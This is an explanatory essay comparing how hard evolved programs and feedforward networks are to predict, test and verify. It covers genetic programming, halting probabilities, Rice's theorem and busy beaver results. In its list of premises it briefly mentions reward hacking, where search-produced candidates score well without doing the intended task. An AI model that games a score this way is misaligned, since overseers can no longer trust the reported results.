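# Whether Evolved Programs with Memory and Loops Are Harder to Predict, Test and Verify than Feedforward Networks

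## Evolved programs, feedforward networks and the three questions

An evolved program is the product of a search that repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. Genetic programming is the family of methods that run such searches, using mutation, recombination and selection. A feedforward network is a neural network whose signals pass once from input to output, with no cycles and nothing stored between inputs. Either kind of system can steer a robot or schedule jobs on a computer. A feedforward network performs the same arithmetic operations in the same order every time, while an evolved program may contain loops, store values and run for a number of steps not fixed in advance. Whether evolved programs are harder to predict, whether they are harder to test and whether they are harder to verify are three separate questions. Any difference in difficulty could also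 have several causes, because the two kinds of system differ in more than one respect.

Evolved code already runs in industry. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an evolutionary coding system of the same name. It reports that a scheduling rule the system evolved had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that an evolved circuit design had gone into the next generation of Google's AI chips. Any Google Cloud customer can now run the system on its own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

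### The evolutionary loop

Genetic Programming Inc.'s *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (2003) works through a search small enough to follow by hand. The target is the formula x² + x + 1 on the range from −1 to 1, and candidate formulas can contain x, constants and the four arithmetic operations. The population has only four candidates, although real populations hold thousands. The computer generates these four at random: x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x.

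Next, a piece of code called the evaluator runs each candidate and scores it with the fitness function. The search uses these scores to decide which candidates to keep. A simple fitness function here adds up the absolute errors at 21 values of x, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, so lower scores are better. The four candidates then score 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7.

Selection picks parents at random but favours better scores, so a poor candidate still has some chance. Variation then makes the next generation. The search copies x + 1 unchanged. It mutates the constant 2 by replacing it with a random fragment, x/x, which equals 1 (division by zero is also set to return 1), and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0. Recombination cuts a piece out of one parent and pastes it into another. One splice gives x, which doesn't help. The other starts from x² + 1, stored as 1 + x·x, and replaces one x with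 (x + 1) from the best candidate. This gives 1 + (x + 1)·x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1 and has zero error, so the run stops. Real runs usually take dozens of generations and may never find an exact answer.

This loop uses only an expression's score, not its meaning. A formula can have zero error at all 21 points and still differ from the target, for example if it equals the target plus a term that is zero only at those points. Here a line of school algebra shows whether the two formulas are equal, but a larger program may have no such short proof.

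The mutation in this example was blind, and blind changes to ordinary source code mostly break the program. *Satori-SWE* (2025), a paper on automated software repair, notes that random edits often break the syntax or leave variables undefined. It is now common to ask a language model for the change instead. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Evolution through Large Models*, using a short function that adds four bits and takes the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs, misnaming the four variables and changing the two to a three, and asked for a repair in a single mutation. The success rate of blind mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A small language model trained on human code edits could fix all five at once.

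AlphaEvolve works this way. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model receives some of the better-scoring programs and proposes modified versions, which ordinary deterministic code then scores. The rest of the loop is the same as in earlier evolutionary methods.

The source of mutations also affects which programs a search is likely to reach, though, apart from the fitness function. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested language models on small robot-control programs, using chains of 300 successive mutations with no selection. The median chain visited about 10 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for blind mutation. One model never left a single structure, while another reached 225.

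### What evolution produces

The formula above is an expression tree, the classic form of an evolved program, with operations at the branching points and inputs and constants at the leaves. Such a tree has no loops or memory unless the designer includes operations for them in the set that evolution can use.

Linear register programs look more like machine code. They are lists of instructions that read and write numbered storage cells. An instruction might, for example, add one to a cell. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) found a related form, the stack-based program, in 37 of the 54 papers it covered. In a stack-based program, each instruction takes its arguments from the top of a stack. If the stack holds too few, the machine skips the instruction, so nearly any sequence of instructions will run.

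Evolution can also work on ordinary source code. One method stores each candidate program as a list of whole numbers and uses them to choose among the rules of a grammar. If the grammar allows five kinds of statement and the next number is 12, the method divides 12 by five, gets a remainder of 2, and, counting from zero, adds the third kind to the program. A grammar that includes `while` can yield Python functions with loops. Candidates can be much longer when a language model makes the changes. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's can be hundreds of lines long.

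Finally, the candidate can be a neural network, with the search varying which units connect to which and how strongly. If the search adds a connection that leads backwards, the network becomes recurrent, meaning that part of its output or internal activity goes back in at the next step. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), Alan Turing described simple networks in 1948 that could learn by what is now known as a genetic algorithm. An evolved system may therefore have loops and memory or lack them, since "evolved" describes only how someone obtained it.

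### The feedforward network

Albarghouthi treats a feedforward network as a graph without cycles, in which each node computes a number from its inputs. His smallest example has one input, x. A middle node computes 2x + 1, and the output node applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network therefore computes max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3, the middle node gives 7 and the output is 7. For x = −2, the middle node gives −3 and the output is 0.

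Both inputs require one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, and feeding in 3 a second time gives 7 again, whatever inputs came between. A network with millions of nodes works the same way. Its wiring fixes the number of operations before any input arrives, and earlier inputs don't affect its output.

### State, recurrence and unbounded computation

State is stored information that lets a system respond to the same input differently at different times. Recurrence means feeding a result back into the operation that produced it. In unbounded computation, the number of steps or the amount of memory has no limit fixed in advance. "Memory and loops" covers all three, but a system can have one without the others.

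A thermometer routine that reports the change since the last reading has state, because it may return 5 and then 0 when given 20 degrees twice. However, it stores only the previous input and doesn't use its results in later calculations. A counter that adds one at each call and returns to zero after 59 has both state and recurrence, since it computes each count from the one before. Yet each call takes only a handful of instructions, and the counter has just 60 possible states.

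A loop of fixed length can be unrolled, meaning that its passes are written out one after another and the loop is deleted. For example, one can approximate the square root of x by starting with r = x and replacing r by (r + x/r)/2 three times. For x = 2, the successive values are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. This routine is recurrent, but it is stateless because it discards r when it returns. Recurrent networks can be unrolled too. Albarghouthi notes that, given a sentence of n words, one can replace the network by n copies in a row, and n is known before anything runs. In a program, however, the number of passes may be a complicated function of the input.

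This is such a program:

```
while n != 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3*n + 1
return n
```

The program takes a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The same starting number always gives the same run, so the program has no state in the sense above. But nobody has proved that every run ends. Unbounded computation always involves repetition, because a finite program can run forever only by executing some of its instructions again. A step limit, which stops a program after a set number of instructions, bounds the computation but leaves the loop in place.

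### Predicting, testing and verifying

Predicting a system means stating what it will do on some input, or in some kind of situation, without running it there. Testing it means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Verifying it means proving that it meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Albarghouthi writes specifications as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. A single input that satisfies the precondition but leads to a forbidden output, called a counterexample, proves that the system doesn't meet its specification. Proofs of this sort go back to 1949, when Turing showed that a small factorial program always stops and returns the right number.

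The four-line loop shows how little success on one question can help with the others. *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* (Angeltveit, 2026) reports that computers have confirmed that the loop stops for every starting number below 2⁷¹, roughly 2.4 × 10²¹. That would count as verification if the specification covered only those numbers, since every one was checked. The claim that the loop stops for all positive whole numbers is the Collatz conjecture, which is still open as of late 2026. ProofAtlas, a site that collects machine-checked mathematics, has a proof that a fixed positive share of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but this does not establish that all of them reach 1.

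A different specification, that the program returns 1 if the loop stops, is trivial to verify. The loop can exit only when n = 1, so the proof takes one line and needs no tests. But the proof does not help predict how long a run will last. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and from 28 takes 18, while 27 takes 111 and climbs to 9,232 along the way. Some predictions are still easy. We know without running the program that 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, takes exactly ten halvings, though this does not help predict the run from 1,025.

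### What the comparison compares

Two contrasts tend to run together in this debate, programs against networks and stateless systems against stateful ones. Crossing them gives four boxes.

| | Stateless | Stateful |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The evolved formula x² + x + 1; the square-root routine | The counter; an evolved controller that keeps values in registers between inputs |
| Network | A feedforward network | A recurrent network that carries activity from one input to the next |

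An evolved stateful program is in the top right of the table and a feedforward network is in the bottom left, so they differ in both state and representation. If the program proves harder to check, the reason might be its state, or it might be that it consists of discrete instructions rather than weighted sums. Isolating the effect of state requires comparing the counter with the formula, or the recurrent network with the feedforward one. For the effect of representation, one has to compare programs with networks when both have state or both lack it.

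The table doesn't show whether a computation is bounded, so the loop that may never stop is in the same top-left box as a formula that takes three operations. A system's box can also depend on what one counts as part of the system. Albarghouthi describes a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, and one of its inputs is the previous steering action. The network is stateless, but the control system around it has state because it must store that action and supply it next time.

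With this in hand, the claim under examination can go down premise by premise:

1. Evolutionary search can produce programs that loop, store values and run for an unknown number of steps.
2. A feedforward network does none of this.
3. Loops and stored values make behaviour depend on history and on the length of the run, and for languages that are Turing complete (able, given unlimited time and memory, to compute whatever any computer can) no general method settles every such question.
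4. The search rewards the score alone, so nothing in it favours programs that people can follow or prove correct, and some candidates will score well without doing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking.
5. Therefore evolved programs are harder to predict, test and verify than feedforward networks.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 1 is true as a claim about what can happen, but it leaves open how often it does. Sobania and colleagues found that evolutionary methods did worse on tasks that need iteration or recursion. No paper reported a solution for three of the 29 tasks in the standard benchmark suite, one of which was Collatz Numbers. Georgiev and colleagues gave every candidate a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, so no run in their searches could go on forever. Premise 3 is about whole classes of programs, and the program a search produces may be as easy to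 analyse as the counter. The step to the conclusion also makes the diagonal jump across the table.

The main counterclaim to that last step is that people can read and analyse code but cannot read weights. Google DeepMind argues for its data-centre rule by citing the "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" of human-readable code. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of large language models, which are very large networks, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Another point in favour of programs is that a sorting routine has a complete specification, whereas a network that recognises cats has none because nobody can define a cat mathematically. Albarghouthi thinks full correctness is an unrealistic goal for such networks and instead proves narrower properties, for example that a slight change in an image's brightness does not change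 its label.

How far the counterclaim applies depends on the code. Sobania and colleagues report that genetic programming produces code very different from what people write. Georgiev and colleagues concede that the programs are not easy to interpret when they come from their main way of using AlphaEvolve, in which each candidate is itself a search procedure. Even code that is easy to read can be hard to predict, and no one yet knows whether the four-line loop above always stops.

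## What loops and memory add to the space of programs

For inputs of a fixed size, loops and memory add nothing to what a program can compute. For example, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one bit, because each of the eight possible inputs can give 0 or 1. Loop-free combinations of AND, OR and NOT can express all of them, in the worst case by listing the inputs that should give 1. Loops and memory matter when a single program has to handle inputs of every length. They also let a short program carry out a very long computation.

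### From fixed expressions to unlimited memory

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. A loop-free circuit can find the parity with XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. For four bits the circuit is x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₄. On the string 1011 its three gates output 1, 0 and 1 in turn, and the final 1 means the parity is odd. This circuit takes only four inputs, so five bits need a larger one, which a search limited to loop-free circuits has to find from scratch. *Experimental Results and Analysis*, a chapter on evolving Boolean circuits, accordingly lists three-bit and four-bit parity as two separate test problems.

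One stored bit removes the limit:

```
s = 0
for each bit b in the input:
    s = s XOR b
return s
```

The stored bit s flips whenever the program reads a 1 and otherwise stays the same. On the input 1011, it takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 1. The same program works for a million bits. Unrolling it for four bits produces the four-bit circuit, plus an XOR with zero at the start that doesn't change the result.

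This program is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. One stored bit gives two states, and k stored bits give 2ᵏ. Three states are enough to tell whether a binary number of any length is divisible by three. A finite-state machine that reads each symbol once also stops when the input ends.

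A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one if brackets can be nested to any depth. There are 1,001 strings made up of 0 to 1,000 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave a 1,000-state machine in the same state, say those with 400 and 700 brackets. If 400 closing brackets are then added to each, the machine must give the same verdict on both, although only the first string balances. A machine with more states can handle deeper nesting, but it still has a limit.

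A program can check that brackets of one kind are balanced by using a counter with no upper limit. The counter goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the brackets balance if it never goes below zero and ends at zero. With several kinds of bracket, counting is not enough, since `([)]` has the right number of each kind in the wrong order. The program then needs a stack. It puts each opening bracket on the stack, and at each closing bracket it takes off the most recent one and checks that the two match. One stack is not enough to check that a string consists of some a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, because matching the b's against the stored a's removes the record needed to check the c's.

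Unlimited memory that a program can read and write anywhere removes this obstacle too. If the program can also repeat its instructions without limit, it becomes Turing complete, but then no general method can decide whether such a program will ever stop.

With loops, a program's length no longer limits how long it can run. A loop-free program with 100 instructions executes at most 100 instructions. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives a family of programs with loops whose size grows linearly while the number they count to doubles with each program.

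A feedforward network has fixed wiring, so it belongs with the loop-free expressions. Adding external memory can expand what a neural network is able to compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model with a limit on the length of its input is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Schuurmans then connected an existing model, with its weights unchanged, to an external read-write memory and showed that the combination could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program.

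### How memory and loops entered genetic programming

Early genetic programming mostly evolved programs without loops or memory. John Koza's books of 1992 and 1994 established the field, and the vast majority of their problems used only the four arithmetic operations and a conditional, according to his later patent, *Genetic programming problem solver with automatically defined stores loops and recursions*.

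Teller (1994), in *Turing completeness in the language of genetic programming with indexed memory*, proved that ordinary genetic programming is not Turing complete and that adding indexed memory makes it so. Indexed memory is a row of numbered cells with two operations. READ(X) returns the contents of cell X, and WRITE(Y, X) puts the value Y into cell X.

A proof of this kind shows that a language can imitate a Turing machine, which consists of a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square of the tape at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one state and one symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter. According to the University of Washington course page *Applying Turing Completeness*, the language must be able to represent the current state, represent a tape of whatever size the computation needs, carry out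 any table of rules, and repeat this without limit.

Indexed memory can meet the first two requirements if cell 0 holds the state, cell 1 holds the position of the head and the cells from 2 onwards hold the tape. Suppose one rule applies in state 3 when the head is over a 0, and that it writes a 1, moves right and enters state 5. It becomes:

```
if READ(0) = 3 and READ(READ(1)) = 0:
    WRITE(1, READ(1))
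    WRITE(READ(1) + 1, 1)
    WRITE(5, 0)
```

The inner READ(1) returns the head's position, and the outer READ returns the symbol there. The three writes then change the tape, the position and the state. A Turing machine has finitely many rules, so a finite expression with one such branch per rule covers them all, as long as only one branch runs on each pass. The expression contains no loop, so something outside it has to run it repeatedly, preserving the memory between runs, until the simulated machine stops. The result therefore depends on repeated execution as much as on memory, and it requires unlimited memory cells.

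Real systems have limited memory. In *The Evolution of Mental Models*, a companion study, Teller gave evolving programs 20 memory cells for a task in which they pushed boxes around a six-by-six grid. These programs are finite-state machines, but even if each cell could hold only ten values, the memory would have 10²⁰ configurations, and listing them at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Programs that made good use of their memory quickly and permanently displaced those that reacted only to their present input. A search may therefore settle on stateful programs even if nobody asked for them, provided that the components available to it allow state and the task rewards it.

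Indexed memory is awkward for evolution, though, because a mutation in one step can break a later step that hasn't changed. Lones's lecture slides, *Genetic Programming*, give the example of a program that writes 2 into cell 0, writes 4 into the cell whose number is in cell 0, and then reads cell 2, which gives 4. If a mutation changes the 2 to 3, the 4 goes into cell 3, and reading cell 2 gives 0. If the mutation changes it to 12, the 4 might go outside the memory. Lones notes that data structures such as stacks can express less than full memory but are less susceptible to bad mutations.

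In 1996 Langdon, a genetic programming researcher, compared the two kinds of memory on three classic problems: recognising correctly nested brackets, recognising nested brackets of several types, and evaluating arithmetic in postfix notation, in which "2 3 +" means 2 + 3. For the two bracket problems, the search had only positive and negative examples. Evolution found general solutions, and Langdon later concluded in *Genetic Programming and Data Structures* that a suitable data structure worked better on these problems than simple indexed memory. A stack has only one accessible end, so one part of a program has fewer ways to overwrite data that another part relies on.

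Other researchers let evolution build the control structure as well. *Evolving Turing-Complete Programs for a Register Machine with Self-modifying Code*, from 1995, evolved binary machine code directly, with jumps, loops, recursion and a large indexed memory. Program and data shared the same memory. Koza's patent divides an evolved loop into four parts: the set-up, the test for whether to continue, the body and the update of the loop's variables. An evolved recursion also has four parts, with a "ground" branch in place of the set-up. Programs in the first generation have no loops. During the run, special operations create, duplicate and delete loops, recursions and memory stores, and every part of a loop can keep changing. The person running the search therefore does not decide in advance whether the final program will loop or how much it will store.

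Genetic programming can be made Turing complete without new instructions. In *Turing-complete data structure for genetic programming*, Yabuki and Iba (2003) did this by connecting ordinary expression trees into a recurrent network. They used this structure to evolve classifiers for formal languages.

Evolution may not find a program even if the language can express it. Eastwood (2013), in *Genetic Programming for the Evolution of Functions with a Discrete Unbounded Domain*, built two systems whose programs could store an unlimited amount of data, in memory at least as capable as a Turing machine's tape. In the first, the programs were expression trees full of "if" statements. It succeeded only on the simplest of the languages that a finite-state machine can recognise. In the second, each program was a finite-state machine with a tape attached. It succeeded on the finite-state languages and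 on several that need more memory, including some that a single stack cannot handle. Both systems processed each input character in a single step, so their running time was limited even though their memory was not. Lones advises students to add memory and loops only when necessary, and remarks in the slides that few people use the available methods for adding memory.

### How random programs behave

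One way to learn what difficulties a search faces is to study random programs, which selection has not shaped. Langdon argues that a large number of random programs of a given length is a sample from the whole search space, and that mathematical analysis can sometimes turn estimates from the sample into proofs.

*The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* reports that almost all long random programs without loops are constants, which means that they give the same output whatever the input. Each instruction overwrites some data, and after enough instructions no trace of the input remains. With an input of n bits and a memory of N bits, 90% of random programs are constants at a length of about 1.6 × n × 2ᴺ instructions, which is roughly 820 for a two-bit input and eight bits of memory.

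Most Turing-complete programs never finish. Langdon and Poli (2005) studied this in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes* using T7, a machine they designed to be small enough to analyse and based on an existing minimal computer, the F-4. T7 has seven instructions, of which one adds, four copy data, one jumps unconditionally and one jumps only if a condition holds. These are enough for Turing completeness if the memory is unlimited. Langdon and Poli showed mathematically and experimentally that the fraction of programs that halt falls towards zero as programs get longer, roughly as one over the square root of the length. Ignoring a constant factor, about 10% of programs with 100 instructions halt, 1% of those with 10,000 and 0.1% of those with a million.

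A simplified version of the machine is enough to get the square root. Suppose a program has L instructions and stops only by running past the last one, and suppose jumps are common and land on random instructions. Once the program has executed k different instructions, a jump has a k/L chance of landing on one of them. Treat any such return as the start of an endless loop. The risk is small at first and grows with every new instruction, and added up over the run it comes to about k²/(2L) if nearly every instruction jumps. This becomes large when k is around √L, so a run typically gets through about √L different instructions before it starts to repeat itself. At each of them there is about a 1/L chance that the instruction is the last one and the program stops. Multiplying √L by 1/L gives 1/√L. (The same arithmetic explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.)

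The actual machine is more complicated, because only some of its instructions are jumps and a conditional jump may let a program out of a loop. In *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, Poli and Langdon (2006) modelled execution as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The state can be the number of different instructions executed so far, with two possible endings, "halted" and "looping". The probabilities of moving between states can be used to compute the probability of each ending without running any programs. Poli and Langdon report that the model fits the empirical data accurately, and it gives the halting probability for programs with millions of instructions. It also shows that the number of instructions executed by halting programs grows only as the square root of program length, so a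 million-instruction program that halts has typically executed on the order of a thousand instructions.

The theory described an idealised machine, so Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, tested it in simulations of a small T7 computer with finite memory. As the theory predicted, at most a vanishingly small fraction of programs were usable. Langdon and Poli also added an explicit stop instruction, but the space still scaled poorly. However, loops preserved some of the variation that long loop-free programs destroy, which left room for more interesting functions.

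The exact rate in the square-root law depends on the machine. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) counted all the small Turing machines with two symbols, starting from a blank tape. A third of those with one state halt, and the share declines slowly, to 30.4%, 28.5% and 27.1% for two, three and four states. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* reports that about 76% of simple register machine programs still halt at a length of eight instructions. These programs are tiny, and the shares may keep falling for longer ones. But Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* describes universal machines on which the share can never fall to zero. On such a machine, the first few bits of a program may select a simpler machine that always stops. If this prefix is ten bits long, one program in 1,024 starts with it, and all of those programs halt, whatever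 their length.

The T7 result describes programs drawn at random from the whole space, so it does not give the chance that an evolved program hangs. Evolved programs descend from candidates that scored well, and a candidate that never returns an answer usually gets no score, or a very bad one, so it leaves few descendants or none. Suppose a search starts with 1,000 random programs and 1% of them halt. Selection then breeds from about ten programs, and their offspring differ from them by an edit or two, unlike new random programs. The number of halting programs also keeps growing with program length, even as their share shrinks. With seven choices for each instruction, there are at least 7ᴸ programs of length L, and 7ᴸ divided by √L still grows rapidly with L.

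Random programs that halt are a poor guide to evolved programs that loop. In the simplified T7 model, random halting programs never execute an instruction twice, so they behave like short loop-free programs surrounded by unused code. Similarly, in Wolfram's data on register machines, the most common running time of a halting machine equals its length, as it would for a program that runs straight through from top to bottom. Rare machines run much longer, and the longest halting runs for lengths one to eight are 1, 3, 5, 10, 16, 37, 215 and 1,280 steps. A search for a program that computes parity or matches brackets favours such exceptions, because it rewards programs that repeat a loop many times and then leave it.

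The T7 study does describe the programs that mutation supplies to selection. Blind mutation that writes long stretches of new machine code will mostly produce programs that hang, and the evaluator will spend much of its time running them unless a step limit cuts them off. Selection checks halting only on the inputs it tries, so survival alone does not prove that a program halts on others.

### One edit inside a loop

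The offspring of a good program usually differ from it by a small edit, so their behaviour depends on how far the edit's effects spread. An edit to a loop's body takes effect on every pass, which is equivalent to unrolling the loop and making the same edit in every copy of the body.

Replacing one XOR gate with OR in the four-bit parity circuit makes it wrong on 4 of the 16 strings, because the two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, which happens for a quarter of all strings. The same change in the loop makes s stay at 1 after the first 1. The program then outputs 1 for any string that contains a 1, which is wrong for 7 of the 16 strings. As strings get longer, the altered circuit's error rate stays at a quarter, while the altered loop's approaches a half.

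Errors that compound grow much faster. A program that multiplies a number by 1.1 fifty times gives about 117 times the original. If it uses fifty separate instructions and a mutation changes the multiplier in one of them to 1.2, the result rises by 9%. If it repeats one instruction in a loop, the same mutation makes the result about 9,100 times the original, or about 78 times what it should be.

Edits to the condition that ends a loop have no counterpart in straight-line code. The four-line program from the Collatz conjecture continues while n is not 1. Changing that 1 to a 0 makes every run endless, because neither of the program's two steps can turn a positive number into zero. Runs that used to stop at 1 now repeat 4, 2, 1 forever.

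Stored values can also carry an error from one input to the next. If the parity program reports s after every bit and a single flip goes wrong, every later report is wrong too, until a second error cancels the first.

But loops can also shrink a disturbance. If the square-root routine for x = 2 starts from 3 instead of 2, it gives 1.4150 after three passes, against 1.4142 for the original. The difference has shrunk from 1 to less than 0.001. An edit to the formula inside the loop, however, can change the value the loop settles on, and further passes then bring the result closer to that wrong value.

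Many mutations have no effect on a program's output. A mutation changes some intermediate value, but a later operation removes the difference. For example, if the next step only checks whether a number is positive, changing it from 7 to 9 doesn't affect the result. Langdon (2022), in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, calls this failed disruption propagation. Langdon uses the effect to avoid re-running code whose results cannot have changed, and suggests that it may be why evolution stagnates, since selection cannot act on changes that don't affect the output.

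A direct measurement would apply the same edits inside and outside loops in otherwise matched programs and compare how often the output changes, and by how much. Such comparisons are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns programs in general. *Jaws 30* (Langdon, 2023), a review of thirty years of genetic programming, cites a growing body of work on automatic bug fixing and program improvement which shows that ordinary programs are not fragile. Mutated code that compiles often runs and produces an answer. Ordinary software is full of loops, so an edit inside one probably does not usually ruin the program. However, a program that runs and produces an answer may still be incorrect. The parity loop with OR in place of XOR produces an answer on every input, even when the answer is wrong.

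## When behaviour can be predicted without running the program

Running an edited program to check that it still works tests only one input at a time, and the run may never end. Predicting a system's behaviour without running it can mean working out its output for one input, what holds for all inputs, or what it will be doing far into a long run. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

Anyone with a feedforward network's weights can calculate its output for a given input on paper. This amounts to running the network, but the calculation is certain to finish after a known number of steps. The run ends at the last layer, so there is no long-term behaviour to predict. Proving that a statement holds for all inputs is harder. The small network max(0, 2x + 1) clearly never gives a negative output, but a network that reads 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to try one by one.

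Some loops are easy to predict far ahead. For example, a counter that starts at zero and returns to zero after 59 will show 40 after a million calls, because dividing 1,000,000 by 60 leaves a remainder of 40. Loops can still make a program hard to predict, test and verify, since even one output may take a run of unknown length.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The most basic question about a program and an input is whether the program stops. Turing, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer questions of this kind. Turing's own version concerned machines that print digits forever. The usual modern version starts by supposing that someone has written a program HALTS(p, x), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program p stops on input x. It is then easy to write another program:

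```
D(p):
    if HALTS(p, p):  loop forever
    else:            stop
```

A program is a piece of text, so D can take its own text as input. If HALTS reports that D stops on this input, D loops forever, and if HALTS reports that D loops forever, D stops. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

For each proposed HALTS, the argument constructs a program that HALTS gets wrong, but it doesn't construct a single program that every method gets wrong. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, so the difficulty is in recognising programs that never stop.

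Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything about what a program computes. It covers any property that depends only on which inputs a program stops on and what it outputs for them, as long as at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has such a property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated this as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" roughly means decidable.

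The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program outputs 7 on every input. To find out whether program p stops on input x, write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 on every input if p stops on x, and otherwise never outputs anything. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether p stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The same construction works for other properties, with some program that has the property in place of "output 7". (If programs that never stop have the property, the construction uses a program that lacks it.)

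Sakharov's encyclopedia entry summarises the theorem as saying that only trivial properties of programs are decidable. This is true only if "properties" means properties of input-output behaviour. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College distinguish these from structural properties, such as whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. An algorithm can decide this by running the machine until it stops, reaches a 501st cell or repeats an earlier configuration. One of these must happen because a machine confined to 500 cells has only finitely many configurations. Similarly, an algorithm can decide whether a program stops within a million instructions on a given input by running it for that many instructions.

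Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. It allows methods that cover a restricted class of programs, methods that sometimes answer "don't know", and proofs about individual programs. For example, no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it returns 1 whenever it stops, but a one-line proof shows that the four-line Collatz program does. Someone with an evolved program needs a proof about that program, and the theorem doesn't imply that this proof will be hard to find.

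### How long small programs can run

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that measures how large a program must be before its behaviour becomes hard to predict, which the proofs above leave open. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before stopping, when started on a tape full of zeros. Machines that never stop are excluded. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Even a five-state machine is tiny, because its whole program is a table with ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol.

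No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. Some individual values can still be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the five-state value using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and general methods settled nearly all of them. Most of these methods look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and cannot be left once the machine is in it.

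Only 13 machines needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, fitted none of the known categories. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that it never halts, and the Coq version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state Busy Beaver value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state one.

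With six states, the step counts become too large for ordinary notation. 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10 to the power 10¹⁰, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. 10↑↑4 has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). The record holder in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, found in June 2025, stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. This is a tower of tens whose height is given by a second tower, whose height is given by a third.

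The value of BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,458,704 undecided six-state machines in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The later figure counts equivalent machines only once. Progress sped up in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), says the growing use of AI solvers was a large factor.

One of the undecided machines is Antihydra. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact rules for it that replace many machine steps with a little arithmetic. After its first 11 steps, two numbers describe everything on its tape, and they then change as follows:

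```
c = 0, n = 4
repeat:
    if n is even:    n = 3*n/2 + 2,    c = c + 2
    else if c > 0:   n = (3*n + 3)/2,  c = c - 1
    else:            stop
```

The number n goes through 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, 86, 131 and 198, while the counter c goes through 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. The machine stops only if n is odd when the counter is zero. Each even value of n raises the counter by two and each odd value lowers it by one, so for the machine to stop, odd values would have to outnumber even ones by about two to one over the whole run.

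Suppose odd and even values come up like tosses of a fair coin. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it falls at once, and half the time it rises by two and then has to fall by three. This gives r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the relevant solution is about 0.618. The chance of ever stopping from a counter of c is then 0.618 to the power c + 1, which is about 0.5% for c = 10 and less than one in 10¹⁰⁰ for c = 500. Predicting that Antihydra runs forever is therefore very safe, but nobody has proved it, because nobody can show that the odd and even values keep behaving like coin tosses.

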